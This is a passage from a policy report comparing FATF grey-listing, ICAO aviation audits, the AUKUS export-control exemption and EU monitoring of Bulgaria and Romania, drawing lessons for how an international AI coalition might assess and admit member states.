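Earlier studies found smaller effects. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment messages. After a grey-listing, the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10%, while the number it sent did not change. They found little sign of an effect on trade. Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro (2017) looked at 126 countries between 1996 and 2014 and found no general fall in capital flows after a listing.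 The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things, since the period covers different lists with different consequences.

A listing usually seems to do a country some economic harm, mostly because foreign banks become more careful about dealing with it. The 7.6% figure is better read as an upper estimate than as a forecast for any one country. Countries that depend on foreign lending are the most exposed, while a listing can do little further harm to countries that are already isolated. Iran, for example, has failed to carry out most of the action plan it agreed in 2016, even though FATF urges all countries to take countermeasures against it.

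### Passing laws and applying them

The best evidence that listing changes what governments do comes from the political scientist Julia Morse. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in line with FATF's standard. The listed countries did so sooner, even after allowing for the conditions that lead to a listing. Her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* explains that foreign banks build FATF's lists into their risk ratings, so firms and banks in a listed country face more questions, slower payments and higher costs. They then press their government to pass the law that FATF wants.

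Morse measured whether countries adopted a law, though summaries of this research often claim more broadly that grey-listing "works". A parliament under pressure from its banks can pass such a law in a few months, and a foreign bank can check remotely that it exists. No comparably strong study has examined whether prosecutors use it.

Eleven of the 18 countries on the grey list in late 2026 had been on it before and left between 2013 and 2018: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, Venezuela and Vietnam. The action plans of those years consisted largely of legal tasks, such as making terrorist financing a crime, creating a power to freeze assets or setting up a financial intelligence unit. The countries completed their plans and FATF removed them from the list, but the next evaluation, which graded results as well as laws, found them deficient.

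That suggests the first listing got laws passed but did not get them used much. It does not prove that the first reforms were hollow, because FATF had raised the standard, and a country might have improved and still failed the harder test.

FATF now asks for more than new laws. Angola's plan includes an increase in money laundering investigations and prosecutions, and Kuwait's three remaining items all concern practice, including accurate records of who owns companies. Bulgaria had to improve its prosecutions of large-scale corruption before it could leave the list. Such requirements are harder to meet by passing a statute, and the time South Africa took to complete its last two items shows that they can delay a country's exit. A government could still try to meet them by opening many easy cases, so FATF asks for cases "in line with risk".

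The gap between law and results is also widest in the countries most exposed to listing. According to AML Intelligence, a trade publication, 43% of FATF's own members reached a high or substantial level of effectiveness in the previous round, but only 14% of the countries in the regional bodies did. Some of these governments want to enforce their laws but lack the staff. For them, a listing adds costs without adding investigators. Pritchett and colleagues described this kind of overloading of weak institutions.

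### Who escapes

Critics have long complained that small and poor countries are penalized for weaknesses that rich ones share. None of the 18 countries on the grey list in late 2026 was a FATF member. The United States has never been on it, despite its non-compliant ratings on company ownership and its poor results in *Global Shell Games*.

FATF answers that it applies the same thresholds to everyone, which is true, but those thresholds count poor ratings. The United States had serious gaps in a few areas and good ratings in most others, so it stayed below the number that leads to referral. A country with many moderate faults can therefore be listed while a country with one enormous fault is not, even if far more dirty money passes through the second. FATF does list its own members, as it did with Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. In 2022 it also listed the United Arab Emirates, a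 large financial centre outside its membership. The 2024 rules put members first in line for review.

These replies are reasonable, but they concern only FATF's part of the process, and the governments that attach penalties to the list can make their own exceptions. The EU's list covers only countries outside the Union, so Bulgaria spent three years on FATF's grey list without being on the EU's. When the Commission updated its list in December 2026, it added Iraq but not Bosnia and Herzegovina, a candidate for EU membership that FATF had listed on the same day as Iraq. In 2024 the European Parliament objected to a proposal to take the United Arab Emirates and Gibraltar off the list. The Commission removed both the following year, in the same update that added Monaco and nine other countries (The Brussels Times, *Money laundering*).

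If an AI coalition counted weak ratings and weighted them equally, it could admit a state with the world's most capable developer and no power to inspect it, and reject a state with no frontier developers and several untidy statutes. FATF partly avoids this problem by singling out six basic Recommendations and making weakness on three of them enough for referral. A coalition could go further and let some failures, such as a regulator having no right to test models, disqualify a state on their own.

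### Russia's suspension

FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, the same day it grey-listed South Africa and exactly a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had already barred Russia from leadership roles and decisions on standards in June 2022, and from project teams that October. FATF said that Russia's actions ran counter to its core principles and violated the commitment to international cooperation on which membership is based.

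Russia's last evaluation, published in 2019, had been fairly good. The suspension did not put Russia on either list, and Ukraine's repeated requests to have it blacklisted have not succeeded. Russia can no longer take part when FATF's members set standards and evaluate one another, but it must still apply those standards, and it remains a member of the regional body for Eurasia, which can evaluate it.

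This arrangement has two advantages. The lists still tell banks only about a country's controls, and a suspended state remains under scrutiny that it might have escaped if FATF had expelled it. The drawback is that a bank reading only the lists would find no warning about a country at war with its neighbour and under heavy Western sanctions. Ukraine argues that the war itself creates risks of illicit finance, from sanctions evasion to arms deals with North Korea, and that FATF should include these in its assessment. This is a serious argument, since the black list exists to warn about such risks. But a listing needs consensus among members that include China and India, and banks already know about Russia from the sanctions.

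### What a public list adds to a refusal

A FATF grey-listing prompts action by foreign banks, the EU's rule-makers, and domestic businesses that want the listing to end, though none of them takes part in FATF's decision. By contrast, when the European Commission twice ended talks with South Korea without finding its data protection adequate, Korea lost a benefit but little else happened, and other governments did not change their policies.

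The published plan also lets opposition politicians and journalists see what their government promised and whether the deadline has passed, so ministers can't blame an unexplained foreign veto. Because every country's items are public, other applicants can compare their treatment, which makes it harder to quietly excuse a friendly country.

Listing a country publicly has drawbacks that a private refusal avoids. FATF cannot control how strongly banks react, and its repeated pleas to spare aid and remittances suggest that some react too strongly. A publicly listed government may also find it harder to concede. As a compromise, the observation year gives a country one chance to reform before FATF lists it.

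For AI, publishing that a state's data centres are badly protected would also help anyone planning to steal a model from one. A coalition could publish each applicant's status and general area of weakness, and share the technical findings only with its members. This would put less pressure on the applicant than publishing the details, but its parliament would still know that its regulator had failed, and roughly why.

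## Aviation safety audits

A passenger on a foreign airline relies on that airline's government to check the aircraft and crew. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created ICAO, each state licenses and inspects its own airlines, and other states generally accept its certificates. ICAO audits the governments rather than the airlines. It started its audit programme in 1999, after accidents became more frequent in the late 1980s and 1990s, and by the end of 2024 it had audited 187 of its 193 member states.

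ICAO asks every state the same few hundred questions and calculates a percentage from the answers, whereas FATF's assessors write long reports and grade results on a four-level scale.

### Eight elements and 790 questions

ICAO divides a state's oversight into eight "critical elements". The first five concern setting up a system and the last three using it. The table gives the average percentage scores of 159 states that ICAO tracked in its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

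| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation (setting up) | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, facilities, staff and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Regulations (setting up) | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. Organisation (setting up) | An authority with clear functions and enough staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
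| 4. Qualified staff (setting up) | Minimum qualifications and regular training for technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Guidance and tools (setting up) | Up-to-date procedures, equipment and safety information for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing (using) | Checks that airlines, pilots and others meet the rules before they start | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance (using) | Planned, continuing inspections of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
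| 8. Resolving problems (using) | Timely action on what inspectors find, including enforcement, and a record of progress | 55.1 | 57.1 |

ICAO used 790 protocol questions in its audits between 2022 and 2024. Each belongs to one critical element and one of eight technical areas, such as aircraft operations or accident investigation. The auditors mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory and leave out questions that don't apply, like those on aircraft manufacturing in a country that makes no aircraft. The state's "effective implementation" score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers.

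The state has to prove that it complies. If the auditors cannot get enough evidence, they record a finding against it, which stays open until ICAO has verified the correction. ICAO sometimes verifies corrections from its headquarters, but mostly for questions about laws, regulations, policies and written procedures. To show that inspectors now do their work, a state normally needs another visit.

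A single percentage gives an outdated procedure for amending regulations the same weight as a failure to inspect airlines. ICAO therefore calculates two further scores, one for the last three elements alone and one for "priority" questions, where a bad answer has a significant effect on flight safety.

The averages show the same kind of gap between law and practice that Global Integrity found in Uganda. Over the ten years, the five elements for setting up a system gained 9.6 points on average, and the three for using it gained 3.7. In West and Central Africa, the 2024 average was 82.6% for legislation, above the world average, but 35.7% for resolving safety problems.

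Staffing is the main obstacle, according to ICAO. About 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation and accident authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because the industry pays better. A similar share have not finished setting up a full programme for inspecting their airlines. Around 40% have no working procedure for increasing penalties, from fines to suspensions, when an airline fails to fix a known problem in time.

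Scores also change a lot between audits. In the 89 cases where ICAO could compare a state's latest audit with the previous one, the score rose in 50, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO sees a tendency to improve, but such large and frequent falls also make an old score a poor guide to a state's present oversight.

### The red flag

ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" when an audit finds that a state lets an airline or another licence holder operate without meeting the minimum standards, creating an immediate risk to international flights. It does this without waiting for the state's percentage score. A state can have a poor score without such a concern.

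Other governments learn more from an audit than the public does. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a non-profit organisation, each audited authority at the time received a full confidential report, which authorised officials of other states could consult. Each state decided whether the public would see the whole report or a one-page chart. ICAO now publishes every audited state's scores online. If a state does not resolve a significant safety concern by its deadline, ICAO puts a red flag on the state's public entry.

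Other countries, not ICAO, decide whether an audited state's airlines may fly to them, and the two largest Western markets have their own systems for deciding this.

### The American rating and the European list

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign aviation authorities since 1992 on whether they can oversee their countries' airlines. It does not rate the airlines themselves. Its checklist follows ICAO's eight elements, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013). The FAA normally sends a team to the country but may rely on other trustworthy information instead.

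The FAA can start assessing a country's aviation regulator when an airline from that country applies to fly to the United States. It has also chosen which regulators to assess by risk. According to an older Flight Safety Foundation article, it scored countries on factors such as problems found in spot checks of their aircraft, groundings and accident reports, and visited ten a year.

The FAA gives a country one of two ratings. Category 1 is a pass. Category 2 means that the country lacks the laws or regulations to oversee airlines to minimum international standards, or that its aviation authority falls short in an area such as technical expertise, trained staff, record-keeping or inspections. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and US airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.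 Letting existing flights continue is lenient, but it also makes it easier for the FAA to fail a friendly country.

Since 2006, the European Union has published a list of airlines banned from flying to the EU. The European Commission decides which airlines to list, with advice from a committee of national aviation experts. It can ban a single airline or, if it does not trust a country's regulator, every airline that the regulator certifies. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, began letting some back in 2009, and lifted the last of the bans in 2018. The Commission can therefore let a well-run airline return before its government has finished reforming, whereas the FAA's rating restricts the airline until the government passes.

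### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015. Thai officials later counted 33 significant safety concerns, mainly about how the government certified airlines, though the number is one in some other accounts. Thailand missed its deadline to resolve them, and on 18 June ICAO gave the country a red flag. The Star (2017) reported that Thai airlines could continue routine flights but not add routes.

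Thailand also scored below the world average in all eight technical areas and was particularly weak in operations and organisation, according to *Thailand expects aviation boost after removal of safety "red flag"* (Creedy, 2017). In response, the government abolished the Department of Civil Aviation and in October 2015 created a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). On 1 December the FAA moved the country to Category 2, after 18 years in Category 1. *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (The Star, 2025) attributes the downgrade to a shortage of technical officers and problems with certifying the transport of hazardous goods. Nine days later the European Commission updated its list of banned airlines and did not include any from Thailand. ICAO, the FAA and the Commission thus assessed Thailand's regulator within one year, and each assessment had a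 different consequence.

ICAO's team returned from 20 to 27 September 2017 to check the corrections, according to CAAT's *Thailand red flag lifted*. A committee in Montreal considered the results on 6 October and removed the flag, and Thai airline shares jumped on the next trading day. Removing the flag meant that Thailand had dealt with the urgent problems, but its oversight was still weak. Creedy (2017) noted in *Thailand expects aviation boost after removal of safety "red flag"* that the country's published scores were below the world average in all eight technical areas.

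Thailand hoped to regain the FAA's Category 1 rating by 2018 but did not do so until 2025. The FAA started a reassessment in November 2024 and made 36 findings, according to CAAT, the Thai regulator. CAAT then revised its rules. The FAA made its final assessment from 10 to 12 March 2025 and restored the rating on 22 April. The Nation's *FAA upgrades Thailand to CAT1, Clears Thai Airlines for US flights* describes two underlying problems: gaps in the law on the regulator's power to enforce safety rules, and too few inspectors qualified on the types of aircraft that Thai airlines flew. Parliament can close the legal gaps with one vote, but hiring and training inspectors takes years, and the regulator has to compete with airlines for them.

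Mexico regained its rating much faster than Thailand. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023, after American experts had made several trips there to help. Mexican airlines depend heavily on flights to the United States, and the downgrade stopped them from adding more while travel was recovering from the pandemic. Thai Airways had already stopped flying to the United States by the end of 2015, so the Thai government had less to gain from a quick upgrade. This difference in incentives probably explains part of the gap, though Thailand may also have had more problems to fix.

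Mexico's speed in regaining its rating is not wholly reassuring. The FAA downgraded it in July 2010, restored its rating after only four months, and downgraded it again in 2021. An assessor in 2010 could easily have mistaken that quick recovery for a lasting one.

### Whether good scores mean fewer accidents

ICAO believes its audit scores predict safety. Its *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) reports that a conference the year before had shown a correlation between scores and accident rates, but gives no figures. The same publication shows that countries with more air traffic tend to score higher. They are also likely to be richer and have newer aircraft, so the correlation could exist even if the audits achieved nothing. ICAO has since found far fewer fatal accidents than projected from the lowest accident rate between 1975 and 1999. But it credits technology and other measures as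 well as the audits, and there is no group of similar unaudited countries to compare with the audited ones.

Direct tests of whether a state's score predicts its later accidents are hard to find. The nearest evidence is *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025), which covers airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. Airlines based in countries with stricter regulation and stronger law enforcement had fewer accidents, after controlling for the airlines' finances. This supports the idea that national oversight matters, but it does not show whether ICAO's questions measure that oversight well. *Conforming with ICAO safety oversight standards* (Button, Clarke and colleagues, 2004) used the FAA's assessments to examine why some countries meet the standards and others don't, but did not look at accidents.

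Crashes are so rare that even a good study of them might find little. *Moving Up* (Barnett, 2013) compared the risk of death per flight in three groups of countries, across about 150 million scheduled passenger flights between 2008 and 2012. In the middle group, which included Thailand and Mexico, the risk was 1 in 6.6 million, three times that of the richest countries, and even this difference could have been due to chance. The poorest group's risk was eleven times that of the middle group. Accident records can therefore reveal very large differences between groups of countries, but a few years of records from one country reveal almost nothing about its regulator.

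The accident record is also incomplete where oversight is weakest, because a country with a poor regulator often has poor accident investigators too. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites an ICAO working paper, which found that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report. The working paper attributed the missing reports to limited capacity and uneven compliance with investigation rules.

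Audits of airlines have a clearer link to accidents. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports that airlines registered under its own audit programme had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. Safer airlines may be more likely to sign up, and IATA has an interest in promoting its programme. But the FAA uses these audits when it approves partnerships between US and foreign airlines, so even in aviation, states do not rely only on one another's regulators.

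### A question list for AI regulators

ICAO's questions on powers, staff, inspections and follow-up would need little change for AI. A coalition could ask whether the law lets the applicant's regulator test unreleased models and see a developer's internal records, much as aviation law must give inspectors access to aircraft and files. It could ask how the regulator worked out how many evaluators it needs, how many it employs, and how many left for AI companies in the past year. It could compare the inspections planned for the year with those the regulator carried out. It could also pick a safety problem the regulator found a year ago and ask for the documents showing who fixed it and when.

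The coalition should ask these questions under ICAO's burden of proof, under which missing evidence counts against the state. The European Commission relied partly on official assurances when it assessed South Korean surveillance. An ICAO auditor who got only an assurance would record a finding against the state. The coalition should also calculate a separate score for the state's use of its oversight system, as ICAO does.

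The American penalty is a precedent for pausing a member's access to new models while its regulator is failing. A pause would not reduce the risk from models the member already has, so the most serious failures, the equivalent of ICAO's significant safety concerns, would need a faster and harsher response.

AI lacks the body of standards that aviation auditors rely on. An ICAO auditor can ask whether a regulator checked an airline's maintenance programme because aviation has decades of accident investigations and detailed international rules on what such a programme should contain. Many airlines also fly the same few types of aircraft, so an inspector who has seen twenty operators knows what a normal one looks like. A country's AI regulator may oversee only one or two frontier developers, whose models and methods change within months. The coalition could establish that a regulator had reviewed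 a safety framework, but it would have no agreed list of what the review should have caught. The proposed International AI Organization, which borrows from ICAO, would have to write much of that list first.

Airlines also lose customers when their planes crash, so they share much of the regulator's interest in safety. An AI company may not bear most of the harm if someone misuses its model, so its regulator would have to resist more pressure than an aviation authority does. AI regulators are also likely to have a worse staffing problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside checks of AI companies, cites governments' inability to match private salaries as a reason to let private auditors do the checks under public supervision.

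The FAA, one of the most respected aviation regulators, failed in its oversight of the 737 MAX. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. ICAO's seventh element requires a state to supervise the people it appoints to do such work, but other countries had relied on the FAA's approval without repeating the checks. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day and the EU soon followed, both before the FAA did. They could act because each had kept the right to close its airspace without waiting for the FAA to admit a mistake. Members of an AI coalition would need a similar right to stop using or sharing a model that another member's regulator still considered safe.

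## The AUKUS export control exemption

In September 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced a security partnership called AUKUS. One part is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and the other is joint work on advanced military technology, including quantum devices, hypersonic missiles and AI. For that work to go smoothly, the US had to decide whether the Australian and British governments would keep American weapons technology from reaching China and other rivals. A coalition that shared AI models with its members would face a similar decision, which makes AUKUS a closer parallel than data protection or aviation.

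The obstacle was the United States' International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Under ITAR, anyone exporting an item on the State Department's list of military goods normally needs a licence or other approval from the department. The rules cover services and technical data as well as hardware, so an American engineer who emails a missile drawing to a colleague in Adelaide is exporting it. After a sale, the foreign buyer also needs American permission to pass the item on to another country. The Commerce Department runs a separate system for civilian goods with military uses.

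Until 2024 Canada was the only country with a broad exemption from these licences. In the 1990s China used Canada to buy infrared equipment from an American firm, and Iranian front companies used it to buy American weapons. Federal Times reports that the US revoked the exemption in 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026) describes a milder step, saying the State Department removed several kinds of items from the exemption. Canada then agreed to tighten its export controls, and in 2001 the US widened the exemption again. Pressure on a country that already had the exemption therefore worked within about two years, but by then American equipment had reached Chinese and Iranian buyers.

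### What "comparable" required

In 2000 Congress decided that any other country wanting such an exemption must have export controls "at least comparable" to the American ones. In 2023 Republicans tried to waive this test for Australia and the UK, but Democrats and the State Department wanted both allies to update their laws first. The defence policy act of 22 December 2023 kept the test. It gave the president 120 days to determine whether each ally had "implemented" a comparable system, and required an immediate exemption for any ally that had.

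The U.S. Code lists what the ally's system must contain. The ally must require American approval before anyone re-exports American items to a third country, and must get binding promises from users of those items about how they will use them. It needs a list of controlled items and something like a watchlist of suspect buyers, and it must share trade documents and background information on companies with American law enforcement. Its controls must cover technology sent by phone or computer and unclassified information given to foreign nationals, and it must have rules on violations and penalties. Congress added two requirements to an older list, controls on military training and a comparable exemption for exports to the US. It left out two others, controls on arms brokers, and cooperation with American intelligence agencies against third countries' attempts to get weapons.

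An assessor could check most of this by reading the ally's laws. Sharing information with American police depends more on conduct, but the act set no minimum number of inspections or prosecutions for any element. The test also covered only items of American origin, so an ally could pass by protecting those items well, however it treated its own. Japan's supplementary rules similarly cover only European data.

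If the president refused, the act required a written explanation to two congressional committees, naming the elements that fell short and what the country should do about them. The president then had to reassess at least every 120 days.

### New laws in Australia and Britain

Australia's parliament passed the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act on 27 March 2024. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill 2023 Explanatory Memorandum* (2023) gives the purpose as a regime "comparable to the one the United States administers".

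The act made it an offence to do any of three things without a permit: supply controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia, pass on certain controlled goods or technology that had earlier left Australia, or provide services related to military items to foreign nationals abroad. The first offence applies when the recipient holds no security clearance from Australia, the UK, the US, Canada or New Zealand and comes from a country that is not on an approved list, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Can I supply DSGL technology to a non-exempt foreign person within Australia* (2024). Each offence carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of 2,500 penalty units, or both, according to the Australian Industry Group (2024). A second Australian act of 2024 regulates the work of former defence staff, which fits the American condition on military training.

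Britain relied on different measures. Its National Security Act 2023, which came into force that December, strengthened protection against unauthorised disclosure of defence information and carries a maximum sentence of life in prison for the most serious offences. The government also extended its export rules that month to certain categories of sensitive information. Comparability, like the EU's essential equivalence, evidently did not require identical laws.

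### A refusal in April and a certification in August

Bonnie Jenkins, who coordinated the State Department's work on AUKUS, told lawmakers in February 2024 that reviews of allies' export controls usually take six to twelve months. In Nextgov's *US reviews export controls in Britain, Australia for high-tech arms sales exemptions* (2024), she described the two allies' progress in terms of legislation, saying that Britain had passed its law and Australia had "a couple of bills" under way.

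On 19 April the State Department did not certify Australia or the United Kingdom. In its public note, *Continued Progress on AUKUS Defense Trade Integration* (2024), the department praised their "significant progress", named no shortcomings and said it expected to finalise the exemptions within 120 days. Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called this a "negative certification" and was perplexed by it. The same week, the Commerce Department greatly reduced its own licence requirements for both countries, and its Bureau of Industry and Security called their export control systems "robust" in *Export Control Revisions for Australia, United Kingdom, United States (AUKUS) Enhanced Trilateral* (2024).

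The State Department told reporters that it wanted to consult industry before the exemptions took effect. The delay may therefore have had more to do with unfinished regulations than with weak controls, but outsiders can't be sure without a public list of the failed elements. South Korea, by contrast, knew which powers its privacy regulator lacked.

On 15 August the department certified both countries (Sidley, *US State Department Publishes DDTC Rule*, 2024). The exemption took effect on 1 September. Both allies had passed their main statutes before the April refusal. Between the refusal and the certification, Australia made its regulations and set a starting date, and the three governments consulted companies on their exemptions for one another.

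Australia's new act was not yet in force when the State Department certified the country. The act started on 1 September, and its three new offences did not apply until 1 March 2025, so the department could assess only the text of those offences and a promise to apply them. Britain published its reciprocal licence the day after the certification.

The public record is about the allies' laws, but the department's written justification to Congress may contain evidence on how they enforced their older ones, and the act allowed the department to include a classified annex. The department also had long experience of licensing exports to both countries. Treaties that came into force in 2012 and 2013 had already let approved British and Australian firms receive some items without licences.

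### Approved companies and excluded technology

Even after a country is certified, its companies must qualify individually. A British or Australian firm must accept compliance terms and pass vetting by the governments to become an "Authorized User". American firms must be registered with the State Department and eligible for licences. Sending the goods or data outside the three countries still requires American approval. This also applies to products that an ally's firm makes from American data received under the exemption.

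The excluded technologies list covers what still needs a licence. Congress required some entries, such as missiles and large drones that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, biological agents, and the design of nuclear weapons. The State Department added others, including launchers for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles and some classified countermeasures. It also added manufacturing know-how for crewed submarines, although submarines are half of the partnership. A company objected that this would disrupt AUKUS, but the department kept the entry to protect critical technology.

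Companies also got other parts of the list shortened. The US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) dropped a proposed exclusion for source code, but added classified intelligence equipment after consulting the Pentagon. According to the department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), about 18% of the licence requests it monitored for the two allies involved items on the list. The department handled these in 16.6 days on average. Australia and Britain keep their own lists, which do not match the American one exactly because the underlying controls differ, so a company may need to check all three.

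### What has come out since

By the end of 2025, more than 700 British and Australian entities had become Authorized Users. That number shows demand for the exemption but not whether users obey its rules.

Congress requires the State Department to report every year on how the exemption operates and on its investigations into violations involving the three countries. The U.S. Code also requires counts of violations that Australian and British parties disclosed, including unauthorised access to data, poor physical or cyber security and re-exports without permission. These reports go to congressional committees. The Congressional Research Service's January 2026 overview of the rules mentions no violations or enforcement cases.

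The department's answers to companies in its final rule of December 2025 give a little more detail. When asked whether enrolling Authorized Users involved audits, certifications or supply chain reviews, the department replied only that governments vet the applicants. When asked to have the governments announce the removal of a company, it told companies to check the current list for changes, so an outsider would not learn why a name had disappeared. It treated a call for common cybersecurity standards as outside the scope of the rule, although weak cybersecurity is an obvious way for technology to leak.

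In December 2025 the Pentagon also completed a review of AUKUS as a whole. Joe Courtney, a Democratic congressman, said in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) that the review had found the partnership in line with the national security interest. The published accounts include no findings on the exemption.

Meanwhile the US has loosened the exemption. A law of 18 December 2025 ended the duty to notify Congress of large sales made under the exemption. It also ordered regular reviews of the excluded technologies list to keep only items that a statute or national security requires, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports*. The State Department's final rule added a separate exemption for certain transfers that support the three countries' armed forces. Committees may have seen compliance reports that justify these steps, but the public has not seen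 any.

### The cost of copying

Australian researchers and companies mostly supported the aim of the new law but objected to its side effects. The Australian Parliament's *Key issues* records the concerns they raised with the Senate inquiry. Ian Chubb, a former chief scientist, said the bill reduced red tape with the US and UK but "raises the bar for the rest of the world", where Australia has many of its scientific partners. The University of Melbourne pointed out that a South Korean researcher, whose country was not on the approved list, might find it harder to work with an Australian team while in Australia than while in the US. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering expected researchers who feared prison to avoid such projects altogether.

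The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the reform, found that Australia's bill did not separate weapons from civilian goods with military uses as clearly as US law does. The US has looser rules for the civilian goods, so an Australian company could face stricter controls than its American competitor. This can happen whenever a country copies one foreign statute without the others that limit it.

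The bill may have been too lax about who counted as Australian. The inquiry heard that it included any permanent resident, while American rules can restrict citizens of sanctioned states wherever they live. The committee thought the government should consider this further. The *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* still included permanent residents, and the State Department certified Australia anyway.

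Against these costs, the government forecast benefits of A$614 million over ten years and almost a third fewer export permit applications, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' *New legislation to unlock billions of dollars for AUKUS industry partners* (2023). This forecast predates the law taking effect. Opposition senators welcomed a commitment to review the law within three years, and that review should give a better idea of the costs.

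### Trust between allies

James Risch, then the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, was the test's sharpest critic in Washington. He argued that both allies already had comparable controls and a proven record of protecting technology, and called the demand for new laws "extraterritorial overreach". Democrats worried that without those laws, sensitive technology would reach China. When the State Department asked for comments on its draft, two respondents opposed the exemption altogether because they expected it to lead to unsecured trade in munitions.

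Risch had a reasonable point about evidence, since an assessor can learn more about a partner from years of licensed trade than from a new statute. But Canada was also a close ally with a long trading record when China and Iran bought through it. A good relationship makes a government more likely to help after a leak, but it is weaker evidence that the country's companies check their customers.

An AI coalition would often have less evidence to judge by, because most applicants have no record of guarding shared frontier models. It could copy the American practice of approving recipients one by one, so that admitting a state would not give access to every laboratory and data centre there. It could also list what it would not share even with approved members, such as the weights of its most capable model. If the G7's talks about "trusted partners" for restricted American models had produced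 a scheme, it would have needed both a list of approved recipients and a list of exclusions.

The suspension clause is a poorer model. If an ally stops running a comparable system, the president can suspend the exemption only if circumstances have also changed substantially and suspension is necessary to protect vital American security or foreign policy interests. The other ground for suspension is that the ally has ended its own exemption for American goods. Weak enforcement alone is therefore not enough for suspension under the 2023 act, although the State Department can still refuse to approve individual companies. The exemption lasts for 15 years, and the secretary of state can then renew it for five by certifying that this is in the vital national interest. The act does not require a new finding that the ally's system is comparable before renewal.

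## Bulgaria and Romania in the EU

The United States could still refuse individual companies after certifying Australia and Britain. A group that admits a state as a full member gives up more control. The EU admitted Bulgaria and Romania on 1 January 2007, although the European Commission had reported three months earlier that their courts and police still fell short. The Commission did not formally stop monitoring them until 2023, so the case is good evidence of how much influence a group keeps over a state after admitting it.

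### How the EU assesses a candidate

EU leaders set the conditions for membership in Copenhagen in 1993. Under the Copenhagen criteria, a candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can cope with competition inside the EU, and the ability to take on the duties of a member. The largest duty is to adopt and apply the acquis, the whole body of EU law.

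Negotiators now split the acquis into 35 chapters. The Commission reports every year on which rules each candidate has adopted and how well it applies them. The member states decide unanimously when to open and close a chapter, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU support for the rule of law in the Western Balkans*.

This method works best where EU law is detailed. Vachudova and Spendzharova (2012) point out in *The EU's Cooperation and Verification Mechanism* that the EU strictly enforced only the adoption of some rules before entry, and that it had few specific rules on corruption to enforce. Most of the acquis concerns market regulation, where Bulgaria and Romania made steady progress. But on the World Bank's measure of the rule of law, they stayed far behind the eight former communist countries that had joined in 2004, and the gap narrowed only slightly in twelve years.

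### An entry date fixed in advance

According to the European Commission's *Monitoring report on the state of preparedness for EU membership* (2006), EU leaders announced in 2002 that they aimed to admit Bulgaria and Romania in 2007 if they made enough progress. The negotiations ended in December 2004, and governments signed the accession treaty in April 2005. The treaty set entry for 1 January 2007 unless the Council, which represents the member states, postponed it by a year on the Commission's advice. After signing, therefore, the EU could not easily threaten anything worse than a one-year delay.

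The Commission did not recommend a delay. On 13 December 2006, nineteen days before Bulgaria and Romania joined, it created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM) to keep monitoring them as members. *Building a constituency for rule of law*, published by the Austrian Society for European Politics (ÖGfE), describes this as a bargain in which the EU got a large say in Romania's internal affairs and Romania got in on time.

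### Benchmarks without a usable penalty

Bulgaria had six benchmarks and Romania had four. Bulgaria had to amend its constitution to remove any doubt about the independence and accountability of its judiciary, investigate high-level corruption without political bias, and report on its cases against organised crime. Romania had to create an agency to check officials' assets and conflicts of interest, with the power to issue binding decisions.

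Some benchmarks had no clear end. For example, Bulgaria had to "continue" reforming its judiciary, and Romania had to "continue" investigating high-level corruption. The Commission did not spell out what would be sufficient for Romania until January 2017, when it made twelve recommendations.

Each government reported by the end of March every year. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 13 December 2006 establishing a mechanism for cooperation* (2006), the Commission published its own findings at least every six months at first and could send experts at any time. In 2008, it took independent experts from member states on its missions to both countries, according to EUbusiness' *Progress Reports on the Cooperation and Verification mechanism*. Vachudova and Spendzharova praise the Commission's reports for their detail, which included the progress of individual criminal cases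 against senior figures.

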